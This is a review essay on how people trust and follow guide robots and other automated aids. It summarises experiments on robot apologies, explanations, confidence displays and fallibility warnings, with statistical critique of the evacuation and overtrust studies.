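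Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the robot using it. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." If evacuees reason this way, a message such as "My camera is damaged" may leave them thinking that the robot is still a good guide. A safer message would state that the robot's directions may be wrong.

The experiment cannot show that the admission caused the recovery, because no partner stayed silent after the explosion. Ratings of ability also rose, from 2.4 to 2.8, on the missions where the partner said it had knowingly taken a faster and riskier route. Some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion. The researchers also told participants to stay as close to the partner as possible, so the study does not show whether anyone would have stopped following it.

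### Admitting an error while it still matters

All of these messages came after the harm was done. *What If It Is Wrong* (Karli, Cao and Huang, 2023) reports the nearest case in which a robot admits an error while people can still avoid acting on it. In this cooking experiment, a robot arm placed ingredients in front of participants, who pretended to cook with them. For some participants, the robot acted as a supervisor and gave step-by-step instructions. For others, it acted as a subordinate that waited for requests and said it was still learning and needed supervision. Once in each of two recipes, it delivered the wrong item, such as a mushroom instead of sausage.

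Participants used the wrong ingredient in 9 of 30 trials with the supervisor robot and in none of the 35 trials with the subordinate robot. Four of the nine had not noticed the error, but the other five had remarked on it aloud and used the ingredient anyway. One of them asked "What if it is wrong?" and then put the mushroom in the pot. A guide robot that points people to an exit is much more like the supervisor than the subordinate.

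In the first recipe, the robot replaced the wrong item without comment. In the second, it waited three seconds and said, "Oops. I think I made a mistake", before giving an explanation or promising to do better. Of the nine cases among the 15 people working under the supervisor robot, eight happened in the first recipe. The ninth happened in the second, but that participant had not noticed the error and used the ingredient before the robot spoke. Nobody used a wrong ingredient after the robot had admitted the mistake.

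This is the best evidence that people will stop complying when a robot tells them it has just given them the wrong thing, but it is still weak. The silent recipe always came first, so before the second recipe participants had already seen the robot make the same kind of mistake and had answered a question about whether it had made any. They might have been more careful the second time even if the robot had said nothing. The robot also handed them the correct ingredient, whereas an evacuee who learns that the robot is wrong still has to find another exit.

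Average trust in the supervisor robot also rose in the trial that contained the admission, from about 63 to 73 on a scale of 0 to 100. Among all participants, trust rose more after a promise than after the explanation that the robot's "vision system sometimes has problems identifying same color food items." Even though this explanation described a continuing weakness, it did not lower trust on average.

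These two effects are compatible. The admission warned people against using one particular mushroom, and it also made the robot seem honest and attentive. That combination is good in a kitchen, and it would suit an evacuation in which the robot has taken one wrong turn but now has the right route. If the robot's map is useless, however, people need to discount everything it indicates from then on, and "I think I made a mistake" does not convey that.

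The delay would also matter more in a building. At an ordinary pace, a person walks about four meters in three seconds, which may be enough to take them around a corner and out of sight of the exit sign.

### The announcement that is missing

No experiment has turned up in which a guide robot says that it is currently faulty or tells people not to follow it, although an obscure or unpublished one may exist. The closest experiments come from a series of virtual-reality studies at Penn State and the University of California, Merced.

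*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which a robot leads a participant through a virtual university building and makes two obvious navigation errors. Then either a gunman enters or a fire fills the building with smoke, and the robot guides the participant away from clearly marked exits. The researchers planned to vary how human the robot looked, to repeat the sessions over time and perhaps to compare the results with people who had no guide. None of the variations they list has the robot warn people about itself.

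In a later version by Holbrook and colleagues, the robot tells one group, "There is an emergency, I will power down", and then stops moving. It stops guiding people but does not mention a fault or tell them to disregard its earlier advice. The researchers included this condition to find out what people do without a robot's recommendations. The paper does not report the results, which could show whether people head for a nearby exit when their guide stops guiding them or stay where they are, as two participants did outside the dark room at Georgia Tech.

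In another study from Holbrook's laboratory, more than half of the participants delayed their evacuation because the robot told them to stay, according to UC Merced. This suggests that a robot's spoken instructions can have a large effect, and people might also obey a robot that says "Do not follow me."

The timing study could have tested an announcement by adding one speech bubble. When people had to choose whether to follow the robot, it would display a message saying that its navigation had failed and that they should use the exit signs instead. The researchers would compare this with an empty bubble at the same moment and count everyone in each group, including people who did not notice the message.

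This test would work better with the robot that had taken the efficient route. After a detour, only 24 percent of people followed the silent robot. If an announcement halved that figure, an experiment would need about 160 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. After an efficient route, 71 percent followed, and about 30 people per group would be enough to detect a halving. The efficient robot is also the more important case, because people have the most reason to trust a robot that worked well until it developed a fault.

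Researchers could show a third group only the message "Use the exit signs", with no mention of a fault. If this worked as well as a message admitting a fault, the benefit would come from naming another way out, and the robot would not need to admit anything.

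## Simulated evacuations in which the robot explains its directions

In the timing study by Robinette and colleagues, the sentence "This exit is closer" worked about as well as a promise to do better in persuading people to follow a robot that had taken a detour. Wagner's group at Penn State later tested several such reasons in a new virtual office, where a crowd ran the opposite way from the one the robot indicated.

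### How many people follow a silent robot

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2019) provides the baseline for those tests. Nayyar and Wagner recruited 480 people through Mechanical Turk and assigned 60 to each of eight conditions. They used the standard procedure, with a figure-eight detour and 40 seconds to get out. The robot directed participants to an exit on the right without speaking, only by moving and gesturing with its arms. In half of the conditions, a crowd of animated figures ran to the left. Participants could not see either exit from where they started.

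In four conditions, a shepherding robot waited at the door, led the way and came closer if the participant did not follow. In the other four, three robots stood at junctions and directed the participant from one to the next.

| Earlier detour | Crowd running the other way | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that only pointed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75% | 27% |
| Yes | No | 60% | 19% |
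| No | Yes | 45% | 2% |
| Yes | Yes | 12% | 3% |

The crowd drew more people away from the shepherding robot than the robot's mistaken detour did. The detour lowered the following rate from 75 to 60 percent without a crowd, which could be chance (p = 0.08), and from 45 to 12 percent with one, which is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001). If the detour and the crowd had reduced the odds of following independently, about 29 percent of people would have followed the robot when both were present, rather than 12 percent. The evidence for an extra effect of the combination is only suggestive, however (p = 0.07).

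One interpretation is that people lose trust in a robot after a mistake mainly when they can see another guide to follow. The timing study fits this, since all its participants could see a lit exit sign and few followed the silent robot after a detour. If this is right, a malfunction announcement should work better where signs or other people show another way out.

The low rates for the pointing robots are harder to interpret. Nayyar and Wagner had no condition without a robot, so some of the 27 percent may have turned right anyway. People have readily followed pointing robots in real buildings, at Georgia Tech and in the later Penn State evacuations. Wagner notes that evacuees may be unable to see the next robot from where they stand, which would be a bigger problem on a small screen.

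### Four ways of asking

Nayyar and colleagues (2020) then gave the shepherding robot a message to deliver, using the hardest situation from the earlier study, in which the robot had already taken the detour and the crowd was running the other way. They assigned 240 new participants to four wordings, 60 to each, and excluded two people because of simulation problems. All four wordings began "Excuse me, would you like to follow me", and three added a reason. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

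| Reason given | Followed the robot | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No message at all (2019 participants) | 7 of 59 | 11.86% |
| None, only the request | 13 of 59 | 22.03% |
| "because I am a robot" | 15 of 60 | 25.00% |
| "because I am an emergency robot" | 19 of 60 | 31.67% |
| "because I know the closest exit" | 26 of 59 | 44.07% |

With the last wording, only one more person followed the crowd than followed the robot. The robot's 44 percent was almost the same as the 45 percent for a silent robot that had made no mistake, so a single clause seems to have canceled the effect of the detour. The claim about a closer exit had the same effect in the timing study.

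As in the timing study, the claim had no basis. The exits were equally far away, and the robot, which had just circled some cubicles, had given no one a reason to believe it knew the building.

Unlike the timing study, the 2020 study did not exclude participants for missing the robot's message. Its attention check asked for their favorite color, not the content of the message. The rates therefore include people who ignored the message, as some people would in a real evacuation.

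People's accounts again differed from their movements. About 47 percent said they had chosen to use the robot's guidance after the emergency began, but only 31 percent of those who received a message ended up in its corridor. Some may have changed their minds on the way. A map of participants' paths that Wagner published shows several people setting off toward the robot's exit before turning to join the crowd.

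### Which differences hold up

Nayyar and colleagues found that people responded differently to the silent robot than to either the "emergency robot" (p = 0.013) or the robot that claimed to know the closest exit (p = 0.00035). People also responded differently to that claim than to the request without a reason (p = 0.018). No other differences were statistically significant, including those involving "because I am a robot".

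Two of the three significant results come from comparisons with the silent robot group, which the researchers took from the 2019 study instead of running it alongside the others. The comparisons are reasonable because the simulation, crowd, pay and source of participants were the same. But people who take online studies can differ from one year to the next, and random assignment guards against such differences only in comparisons among the four wordings.

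Five groups also allow ten pairwise comparisons, and the paper reports no adjustment for making that many. A strict adjustment would require a p-value below 0.005, which only the comparison between the silent robot and the one making the closest-exit claim would meet.

A better test of the main hypothesis uses all four randomized groups together. The researchers predicted that more people would follow the robot as its message became more informative, and the rates rose in that order. A standard trend test gives a p-value of about 0.007, so the wording very probably mattered, though most of the rise came with the most informative message, in which the robot claimed to know the closest exit.

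A second experiment compared the same wording with a much longer message. Of the 59 new participants given this wording, 25 (42 percent) followed the robot, so the earlier 44 percent is unlikely to have been a fluke.

### Does an empty reason work?

Comparing the placebic explanation, "because I am a robot", with the same request without a reason isolates the effect of the added words. The rate rose from 22 to 25 percent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.70). The data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 percentage points to a rise of about 18. An experiment would need roughly 3,200 people per group to detect a three-point rise reliably.

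In their discussion, Nayyar and colleagues compare the placebic explanation with the silent robot, and the rate of following rises from 12 percent with the silent robot to 25 percent with the explanation. That comparison mixes the effect of an empty reason with the effect of being addressed at all, and it was not significant either. They acknowledge this and leave the question to future research, but they write less carefully in the abstract that explanations increase following "even if these messages are uninformative".

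The idea comes from a field experiment reported in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), in which experimenters asked people at a copying machine to let them go first. The experimenters gave no reason, said they were in a rush, or gave the empty reason that they had to make copies. When the favor was small, 60 percent of people agreed without a reason, 93 percent with the empty reason and 94 percent when the experimenter claimed to be in a rush. The researchers concluded that people often respond to the form of a request without thinking about its content.

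People tend to forget that the empty reason made no difference when the favor was large. Only 24 percent agreed with either the empty reason or no reason, while 42 percent agreed with the real one. The famous effect also comes from only about 15 people per wording. The blog post *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the experiment, many of them uncritical.

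A partial replication by Folkes, *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, questioned whether people were ignoring the content of the reason. In the first of its four studies, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the person asking gave a reason within her control, such as not wanting to wait. If people had responded only to the word "because", they would have agreed about equally often whatever the reason.

These findings suggest that an empty reason should do little to persuade people to follow a guide robot, because leaving a crowd to follow a machine that recently got lost is a large favor. Nayyar and colleagues predict the opposite, that placebic explanations may have more influence under the stress of a real evacuation. They could be right if stress leaves people less able to examine a reason, but if danger makes people take the request more seriously, Langer's results suggest that an empty reason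 would have less influence. Neither the browser experiment nor the copying machine study put anyone in danger, so they cannot show which prediction is correct.

Evidence from software is also limited. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) showed 30 people a prototype that recommended food with no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust, but with about ten people per group, the study could have missed a considerable difference.

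A misleading explanation may be more dangerous than an empty one. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used a system whose predictions were unreliable and hard to check. Those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted the system significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. An evacuee directed down a long corridor by a robot would find it similarly hard to check what the robot says is at the end.

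### Claiming authority

Nayyar and colleagues intended the phrase "because I am an emergency robot" to remind people of the robot's authority. With the word "emergency", 32 percent of people followed the robot, compared with 25 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.42). The label may still matter on a physical robot, since some participants in the Georgia Tech fire study gave it as their reason for following.

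The literature review in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) describes findings on authority in other kinds of robots as mixed. In one experiment the review cites, participants working with a human and a robot were more influenced by whichever of them had authority. In another, by Saunderson and Nejat, people complied more with a robot that was not authoritative.

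Wagner nevertheless recommends that guide robots look and act like authority figures, using beacon lights, forceful gestures and commands, because many people ignore alarms. This would help a working robot get people moving, but these signals don't show whether its directions are correct. If the robot developed a fault, it would have to counteract the authority it had established.

### Longer explanations take longer

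A longer explanation might give people more information to judge the robot by. To see how much time it would add, Nayyar and colleagues ran a second experiment with 120 people, four of whom they later removed because of problems with the simulation. One group received the 14-word request that ended with the claim about the closest exit. The other received a 64-word message in which the robot said it knew where the emergency was, had learned all the building's exits and could use its camera to find the closest unblocked one.

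The longer message did not persuade more people. With the long message, 39 percent followed the robot, compared with 42 percent with the short one (p = 0.68). People who received the long message took 7.47 seconds longer to get out, nearly a fifth of the 40 seconds allowed in the 2019 version of the simulation.

The evidence for the delay is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a p-value of 0.004 for a t-statistic of 2.04 with 29 degrees of freedom, but the two-sided p-value should be about 0.05. The degrees of freedom are also puzzling, because an ordinary comparison of 116 people in two groups would have 114. That would give a p-value of about 0.04, so 0.004 may be a misprint. Either way, the result is close to the usual threshold for significance.

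A delay is still to be expected. The 50 extra words would take most people about 12 seconds to read, so many participants probably skimmed them or left before the end. Those people would miss a warning placed in the last sentence. The whole message would take about 25 seconds to read aloud at a normal pace, far longer than a person takes to walk past a robot at a junction.

In the first experiment, by contrast, people who received the shortest message, a request without a reason, took the longest to evacuate. They averaged 36.6 seconds, compared with 30.9 for "because I am a robot" and 32.2 for the claim about the exit. The researchers think this result was spurious, but people may have hesitated because the robot asked them to follow it without saying why.

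Wagner advises against having robots give long explanations or hold question-and-answer sessions during an emergency. The advice is sensible even if the delay was less than 7.47 seconds, because the extra words brought no benefit.

### Reasons to follow and reasons to doubt

Every explanation in these evacuation experiments gave only reasons to follow the robot. A robot could also explain where its directions come from and why they might be wrong, for example by saying, "I am sending you right because my map shows an exit there, but the map is two years old." None of the experiments included such a message, and no other evacuation study seems to have included one, although researchers have tried, for other tasks, explanations that state uncertainty.

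The two kinds of explanation should affect a careful listener differently. Suppose an evacuee thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the robot will guide her safely, or odds of 3 to 2. Given the losses assumed in the 2013 paper by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, she should follow the robot only if that chance is above 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1. A message should therefore persuade her to follow only if a working robot is at least twice as likely to give it as a faulty one. If the designers program the robot to claim in every emergency that it knows the closest exit, a faulty robot will make the claim as often as a working one, so the claim is no evidence that the robot works and she should still not follow it.

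A message about a weakness can lower an evacuee's confidence in the robot. Suppose an evacuee thinks the robot has an 80 percent chance of success, or odds of 4 to 1, and it reports that smoke is blocking its camera. If robots that go on to fail are twice as likely to give that report as robots that succeed, his odds should fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent, and he should stop following it. This works only if the robot doesn't report smoke when there is none. A robot that mentioned possible camera problems in every emergency would give people no reason to change their minds.

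Participants in the 2020 study did not know that everyone in their group had received the same message. They could reasonably have assumed that a robot would claim to know the closest exit only if it did. This makes their response more understandable, but it also means the claim worked by exploiting a false assumption. Wagner argues that it is generally likely to be unethical to deceive, exaggerate or lie to make evacuees comply. By that standard, a real guide robot could not use the most effective wording unless it had first checked the route.

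Even an accurate explanation may lead people to watch a robot less closely. In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2021) asked participants to supervise an unfamiliar robot while doing another task. During the first trials, participants who had received an explanation of the robot's expected behavior concentrated more on their other task and were more likely to neglect the robot. The difference disappeared after participants had watched several trials, and it did not appear in their survey answers. Most evacuees will be new to guide robots, as participants were new to this robot when the explanation had its effect.

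Nayyar and colleagues warn that explanations may cause people to trust robots too much, and that even vacuous or incorrect ones may influence what people do. Wagner and Robinette wrote a book chapter on the subject, *An Explanation is not an Excuse: Trust Calibration in an Age of Transparent Robots* (dated 2020 on Penn State's *Alan Wagner* page). In his 2021 review, Wagner cites algorithms that use explanations to prevent overtrust as an example of the ethical side of this work.

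Penn State lists the *No Time to Explain* project as running until May 2027 with $500,000 from the National Science Foundation. The project includes a study of whether a robot's commands and explanations can improve trust calibration during an evacuation. It also aims to develop ways for a robot to assert authority. These aims could conflict when the robot is wrong, because asserting authority is meant to make people obey the robot even though calibrated trust would require them to judge whether to follow it.

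No one has confirmed the 2020 results in a real building. The researchers had planned physical experiments for that summer but postponed them because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

In the simulation, the robot's exit was always as good as the crowd's, and a physical experiment that only repeated the four wordings would have the same limitation. To test whether an explanation helps people judge a robot, researchers would have to have the robot direct some participants to a usable exit and others to a blocked one. A helpful explanation would make the first group more likely to follow the robot and the second group less likely. If it made both groups more likely to follow, it would be persuading people without helping them judge the robot.

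## Confidence displays and warnings of fallibility in other tasks

The guide robots in the evacuation experiments apologized, made promises and gave reasons, but none indicated how likely its directions were to be correct. Researchers have tested confidence displays in other tasks, such as driving a robot, flying in icy conditions and searching buildings for gunmen. They have also studied what people do after a machine warns them at the outset that it can be wrong.

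These tasks differ from an evacuation in ways that limit how far their results apply to one. Evacuees have seconds to decide, so they can't learn by practice what a display means. They are in danger, or think they are, while nobody in these experiments was. In most of the experiments, people who stopped relying on the machine could easily do the job themselves, but evacuees may see no other way out. A signal that worked in these experiments might therefore not work in a smoky corridor.

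### Taking back control of a robot

*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) studied people who drove a robot remotely. Lewis, Sycara and Walker describe the task in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*. The robot drove through a course of boxes with labels such as "turn right", which the operator could read through its camera. In automatic mode, it followed a fixed course that included wrong turns, but it seemed to be taking directions from QR codes on the boxes and misreading some of them. The operator could use manual control instead.

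In *Designing Robots for Humans*, Holly Yanco, one of the researchers, says that the robot became less reliable early, midway or late in a run. Twelve people drove it without feedback about its confidence, and 16 drove it with one of two kinds of indicator, which the researchers called semantic and non-semantic. Pay depended on speed, collisions, wrong turns and a side task, so operators had reasons both to take over when the robot erred and to avoid watching it constantly.

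Operators with a confidence indicator switched between modes more often and divided control between themselves and the robot better than operators without one, but their trust was no different. Desai and colleagues conclude that the feedback changed how people allocated control independently of trust. The better allocation suggests that people took over more often when the robot's confidence fell.

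However, the operators without feedback were also older, averaging 37 years compared with 22 for those with feedback. Younger people may switch modes faster in a task that resembles a video game, so age could explain part of the difference between two such small groups.

The indicators also increased workload, and Yanco recommends giving feedback only when the robot is failing. Lewis and colleagues note that people rely too much on automation when their workload is high. A display that needs constant watching could therefore cause some of the overreliance it is meant to prevent.

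*Robot confidence and trust alignment* (Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, 2013), a short paper by members of the same team, describes ideal trust as matching the robot's performance from moment to moment. In its summary of the wider project on the grants website Grantome, the team reports that status feedback can improve trust, so the finding of no difference may not hold for all of the project's experiments.

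Speed mattered in the driving task, but nobody was in danger and manual control was always available. Operators could also read the labels and check each turn as the robot made it, which evacuees often cannot do.

### Pilots in icing conditions

An experiment with pilots comes closer to an emergency. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A computer aid helped them detect ice on the aircraft and respond to it. Ice can make an aircraft stall, or suddenly lose lift, and a pilot close to the ground has little time to correct a wrong response.

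Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw its current confidence, which changed as conditions did. The second group had significantly fewer stalls due to ice and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response was not working.

These reversals are the best evidence that a confidence display can help people abandon a course of action they have already started. People following a guide robot would have to do the same if it developed a fault halfway to the exit. But a pilot who has chosen the wrong response can see and feel that the aircraft is not recovering, and the display may have helped mainly by making that evidence easier to interpret. People following a robot toward a locked door have no such evidence until they reach the door.

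The pilots were also far better prepared than an evacuee would be. They were flight instructors, and over 28 approaches they could learn how the aid's confidence related to its mistakes. Most evacuees will see a guide robot's confidence display for the first time during the emergency.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* describes a related icing experiment that compared three groups of nine pilots over 20 simulated approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display, which shows the condition of the aircraft, and one had a command display, which shows the pilot what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without an aid, particularly if they had the command display.

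A robot that points to an exit works like a command display. A status display would give evacuees information, such as "There is smoke in the east stairwell", and leave them to choose a route. The icing results suggest that people would recover more easily from an error in a status display, but only if they know the building well enough to use the information.

### A warning that appears only when needed

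Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, tested a warning that appears only when a person seems to be relying too much on a machine. Participants flew a simulated drone along a road and checked for potholes at a series of points, each time choosing between the drone's automatic inspection and looking at a photograph themselves.

The researchers define overtrust by comparing *P*(auto), the machine's chance of getting an inspection right, with *P*(manual), the person's own chance. A person overtrusts the machine if she thinks it is better at the task than she is when *P*(manual) is actually greater than *P*(auto). Her choice of the automatic inspection shows that she thinks the machine is better, so the software needs only estimates of the two probabilities to detect overtrust. Unlike the definition from guide-robot research, this one doesn't consider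 how bad a failure would be.

In good weather, the automatic inspection was right 90 percent of the time. After six checkpoints, a thunderstorm began and the automatic inspection's accuracy fell to 50 percent, while people's own accuracy stayed above 80 percent. An on-screen indicator showed the drop throughout. In four of the five groups, a cue appeared just after a participant chose the automatic inspection during the storm, if they had also chosen it at at least one of the previous two checkpoints. Each of these groups received a different cue, and the fifth group received none.

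| Cue | Participants | Manual inspections in good weather | Manual inspections later in the storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 22 | 20% | 42% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 19 | 20% | 37% |
| "This choice might not be a good idea." | 29 | 17% | 63% |

The group without a cue did not significantly change its behavior, although the storm was loud, the picture was dark and the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. All four groups with cues switched to manual inspection more often, but only the written warning led to significantly more manual inspections than no cue.

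Okamura and Yamada suggest that the sentence worked best because it mentioned the choice, while the other cues only signaled caution. They also suspect that the sounds of the drone and the storm masked the falling tone. A fire alarm could mask a guide robot's tone in the same way.

The written warning also improved the results. The group that received it got 72 percent of its inspections right in the storm, compared with 60 percent for the group without a cue. People who inspected manually in the storm were right about 86 percent of the time, so the warning closed a little under half of the gap between having no cue and inspecting manually. The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, but they did on a measure of how well people told roads with potholes from roads without them.

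Participants probably relied on the drone partly out of haste. They had 510 seconds to inspect 22 points. The researchers estimated that a person needed about ten seconds to reach each point, then ten more for an automatic inspection or 15 for a manual one, so inspecting everything manually would have taken 550 seconds. Participants had time to inspect about 14 points manually and the rest automatically, so nobody had to rely on the drone throughout the storm, but anyone worried about time had a reason to.

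The results also exclude 78 of the 194 participants, most of whom presumably flew off course and ran out of time before getting far into the storm. Although the researchers had assigned people to groups at random, these exclusions left the groups quite different in size.

Okamura and Yamada conclude that a constant display does not always correct overtrust. Their experiment shows that the display was not enough, but it cannot show that the display had no effect, because every group had one. People might have relied on the drone even more without it. McGuirl and Sarter compared pilots with and without a changing display and found that it helped. But evacuees are more like the drone's operators, who had only a few minutes in the storm, than like these pilots, who were experts with many trials to learn from.

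*Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (2025) describes a shift from constant confidence displays to cues shown only at certain times, partly because watching a display adds to people's workload. One newer method, Pred-RC, predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a confidence cue, and uses the predictions to decide whether to show the cue. A guide robot would need data from evacuations to make such predictions, but the Penn State model of evacuees was trained only on people who followed the robot.

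### A robot that states its confidence

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016), Wang, Pynadath and Hill had people search a simulated town with a robot scout. In each of three missions, the robot checked eight buildings for gunmen and dangerous chemicals and declared each one safe or dangerous. The participant then decided whether to put on protective gear before going in. The gear took about 30 seconds to put on and as long to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it killed the participant's character, and the search of the town started again.

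The researchers recruited 160 people through Mechanical Turk and analyzed results from 140. One version of the robot was always right, while another had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a building safe when there were gunmen inside. Each version gave its verdict alone, with a confidence statement such as "I am 78% confident about this assessment", or with a report of what each sensor had detected. The confidence statements were informative because the robot's confidence was lower when the faulty camera disagreed with its other sensors.

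These are the results for the robot with the faulty camera.

| What the robot added to its verdict | Trust in its ability (1–7) | Decisions that matched its advice | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.31 | 74.2% | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| Its confidence | 6.15 | 84.6% | 91.9% | 97.1% |
| Its sensor readings | 6.07 | 81.5% | 87.0% | 93.7% |

Both additions helped people make better decisions, but neither made them follow the robot less. If anything, they followed it more, but the difference was not significant. They also trusted the faulty robot almost exactly as much as other participants trusted the perfect robot when it stated its confidence (6.18).

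Wang and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty robot more because the added information made it more useful. The information let them work out when to ignore the robot, for example by putting on gear whenever its confidence fell below 75 percent. They could develop such a rule because each time they entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right, but an evacuee has no earlier buildings to learn from.

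The confidence statements also made people feel that they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this. Someone who heard only the percentages would not have known that the camera was at fault. This might not matter in an evacuation, where people need to know whether to follow the robot but do not need to repair it.

When the robot was always correct, people who heard how confident it was followed its advice 87.8 percent of the time, compared with 93.4 percent for those who heard only its verdict. The difference could be due to chance, but a confidence statement may well discourage some people from following correct advice.

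*Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022) gives a different reason for higher trust. The researchers showed 64 civilians and 65 Dutch military personnel videos of someone searching two abandoned buildings with a small drone. In one building the drone gave plain advice, and in the other it added how certain it was. On the second floor of each building, the drone wrongly reported that the way was clear, with "70% certainty" in the uncertain version, and the searcher then came upon a thief or a smoking bomb.

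The drone's statements of uncertainty did not lower trust in it. Before the error, civilians trusted both drones about equally. Afterward, their trust in the uncertain drone fell by about 1.5 points on a six-point scale, compared with almost two points for the other drone. Military participants also trusted the uncertain drone more overall, but their smaller loss of trust in it after the error was not statistically significant (p = 0.09, against 0.04 for civilians). These two results are too similar to show that soldiers and civilians respond differently, and the researchers did not test the difference between the groups directly.

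People can be partly justified in losing less trust after an error if the drone had expressed uncertainty. A drone that reports 70 percent certainty should be wrong three times in ten, so one error is little reason to distrust it and is less surprising than an error by a drone that expressed no doubt.

The result is less encouraging for a guide robot. Under the costs in the 2013 paper by Robinette, Wagner and Howard, people should not follow a robot that is only 70 percent likely to lead them to safety. Participants in the house search heard that figure but could only watch the searcher walk on. The experiment therefore shows that stating uncertainty can protect a machine's reputation after a mistake, but not whether it would have stopped anyone from following the machine into that mistake.

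Kox and colleagues also describe an automated-driving experiment that did measure behavior. Drivers who could see the car's level of uncertainty spent more time on other activities, yet took control faster when they needed to. The display let them relax when uncertainty was low. Evacuees have less use for that benefit, but the faster takeovers are encouraging because drivers, like evacuees, have little time.

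### Telling people beforehand that the robot can be wrong

A robot can also give a general warning that it may be wrong before it offers any advice. This is easy to do because the robot doesn't have to detect a fault or calculate its confidence. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which every participant heard such a warning.

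Participants acted as drone operators who had to identify enemies and spare civilians. Before the task, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction caused by a drone strike. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried, and a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

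The robot told participants that it could process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. Participants were not told that its advice was random. It disagreed with them in half of the rounds, whether they were right or wrong.

| Robot | Participants | Changed their identification when it disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Life-sized humanoid, physically present or projected on a screen | 135 | 58.3% |
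| The same humanoid, online | 146 | 67.9% |
| Box with cameras that spoke like the humanoid, online | 139 | 68.9% |
| The same box, with advice only as text, online | 138 | 65.1% |

Participants almost never changed their answers when the robot agreed with them. When it disagreed, the share of correct identifications fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second. Participants reversed their decisions about whether to kill in 62 percent of those cases in the first experiment and 67 percent in the second.

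In the first experiment, 66 people sat with the physical robot and 69 saw the projection, and the robot influenced both groups about equally. This gives some support for applying results from screens to physical robots. It doesn't resolve the conflict between the simulated and staged evacuations, because those also differed in how dangerous the situation seemed.

In both experiments, people still overtrusted the robot substantially after hearing a general warning that it was fallible. This is often a reason for pessimism about warnings, but it does not show that the warning had no effect. Neither experiment included a group that did not hear the warning, and people might have deferred to the robot even more without it.

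A warning such as "I can be wrong" might not stop people from taking a robot's advice. When two independent judges disagree, the more accurate one is more likely to be right, even if both make mistakes. Someone who thinks the robot is better at the task than she is should therefore take its advice, and the warning will not change her mind unless it makes her think that the robot is worse than she is. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. They already knew that they were fallible too. A more specific warning, such as "I am right about half the time", would have given them the information they needed to reject its advice.

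Whether people changed their answers depended on more than the robot's advice. Those who thought the robot more intelligent were more likely to change their answers, while those who kept their answers had been more confident in them at the start. In the first experiment, initial confidence was 66 on a scale of 0 to 100 among those who kept their answers and 49 among those who changed them. Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian".

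The effect of initial confidence suggests that evacuees who can see an exit sign, or remember the way in, may find it easier to reject a robot's advice. An exit sign stays in view, while the photographs flashed by too quickly for anyone to be sure. But participants could take as long as they liked to judge each photograph and were in no danger. At Georgia Tech, people followed the robot even though they had recently come in through a marked door.

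A general warning may even help the robot keep people's trust. Lewis and colleagues review studies in which faults did not necessarily reduce trust if people knew about them in advance, perhaps because expected faults are less alarming. Kox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged a robot's mistake less harshly after hearing that the task was difficult for it. People might therefore be more willing to keep following a guide robot that got lost if it had warned them that it might.

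Holbrook and colleagues propose measures that make people think for themselves, such as asking them to deliberate before receiving a recommendation or giving advice only when they ask for it. In a building with clear signs, a guide robot could wait for people to ask. Deliberation is harder to recommend during a fire, and a robot that waits for questions would be of little use to people who ignore alarms.

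### Separating three effects

A signal about a robot's reliability can make people rely on the robot less only when it is wrong, rely on it less whether it is right or wrong, or trust it more because it seems candid. Neither trust ratings nor the overall share of people who follow the robot can distinguish between these effects. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (2026) makes the related point that directly assessing calibration requires independent evidence of how well the system performs.

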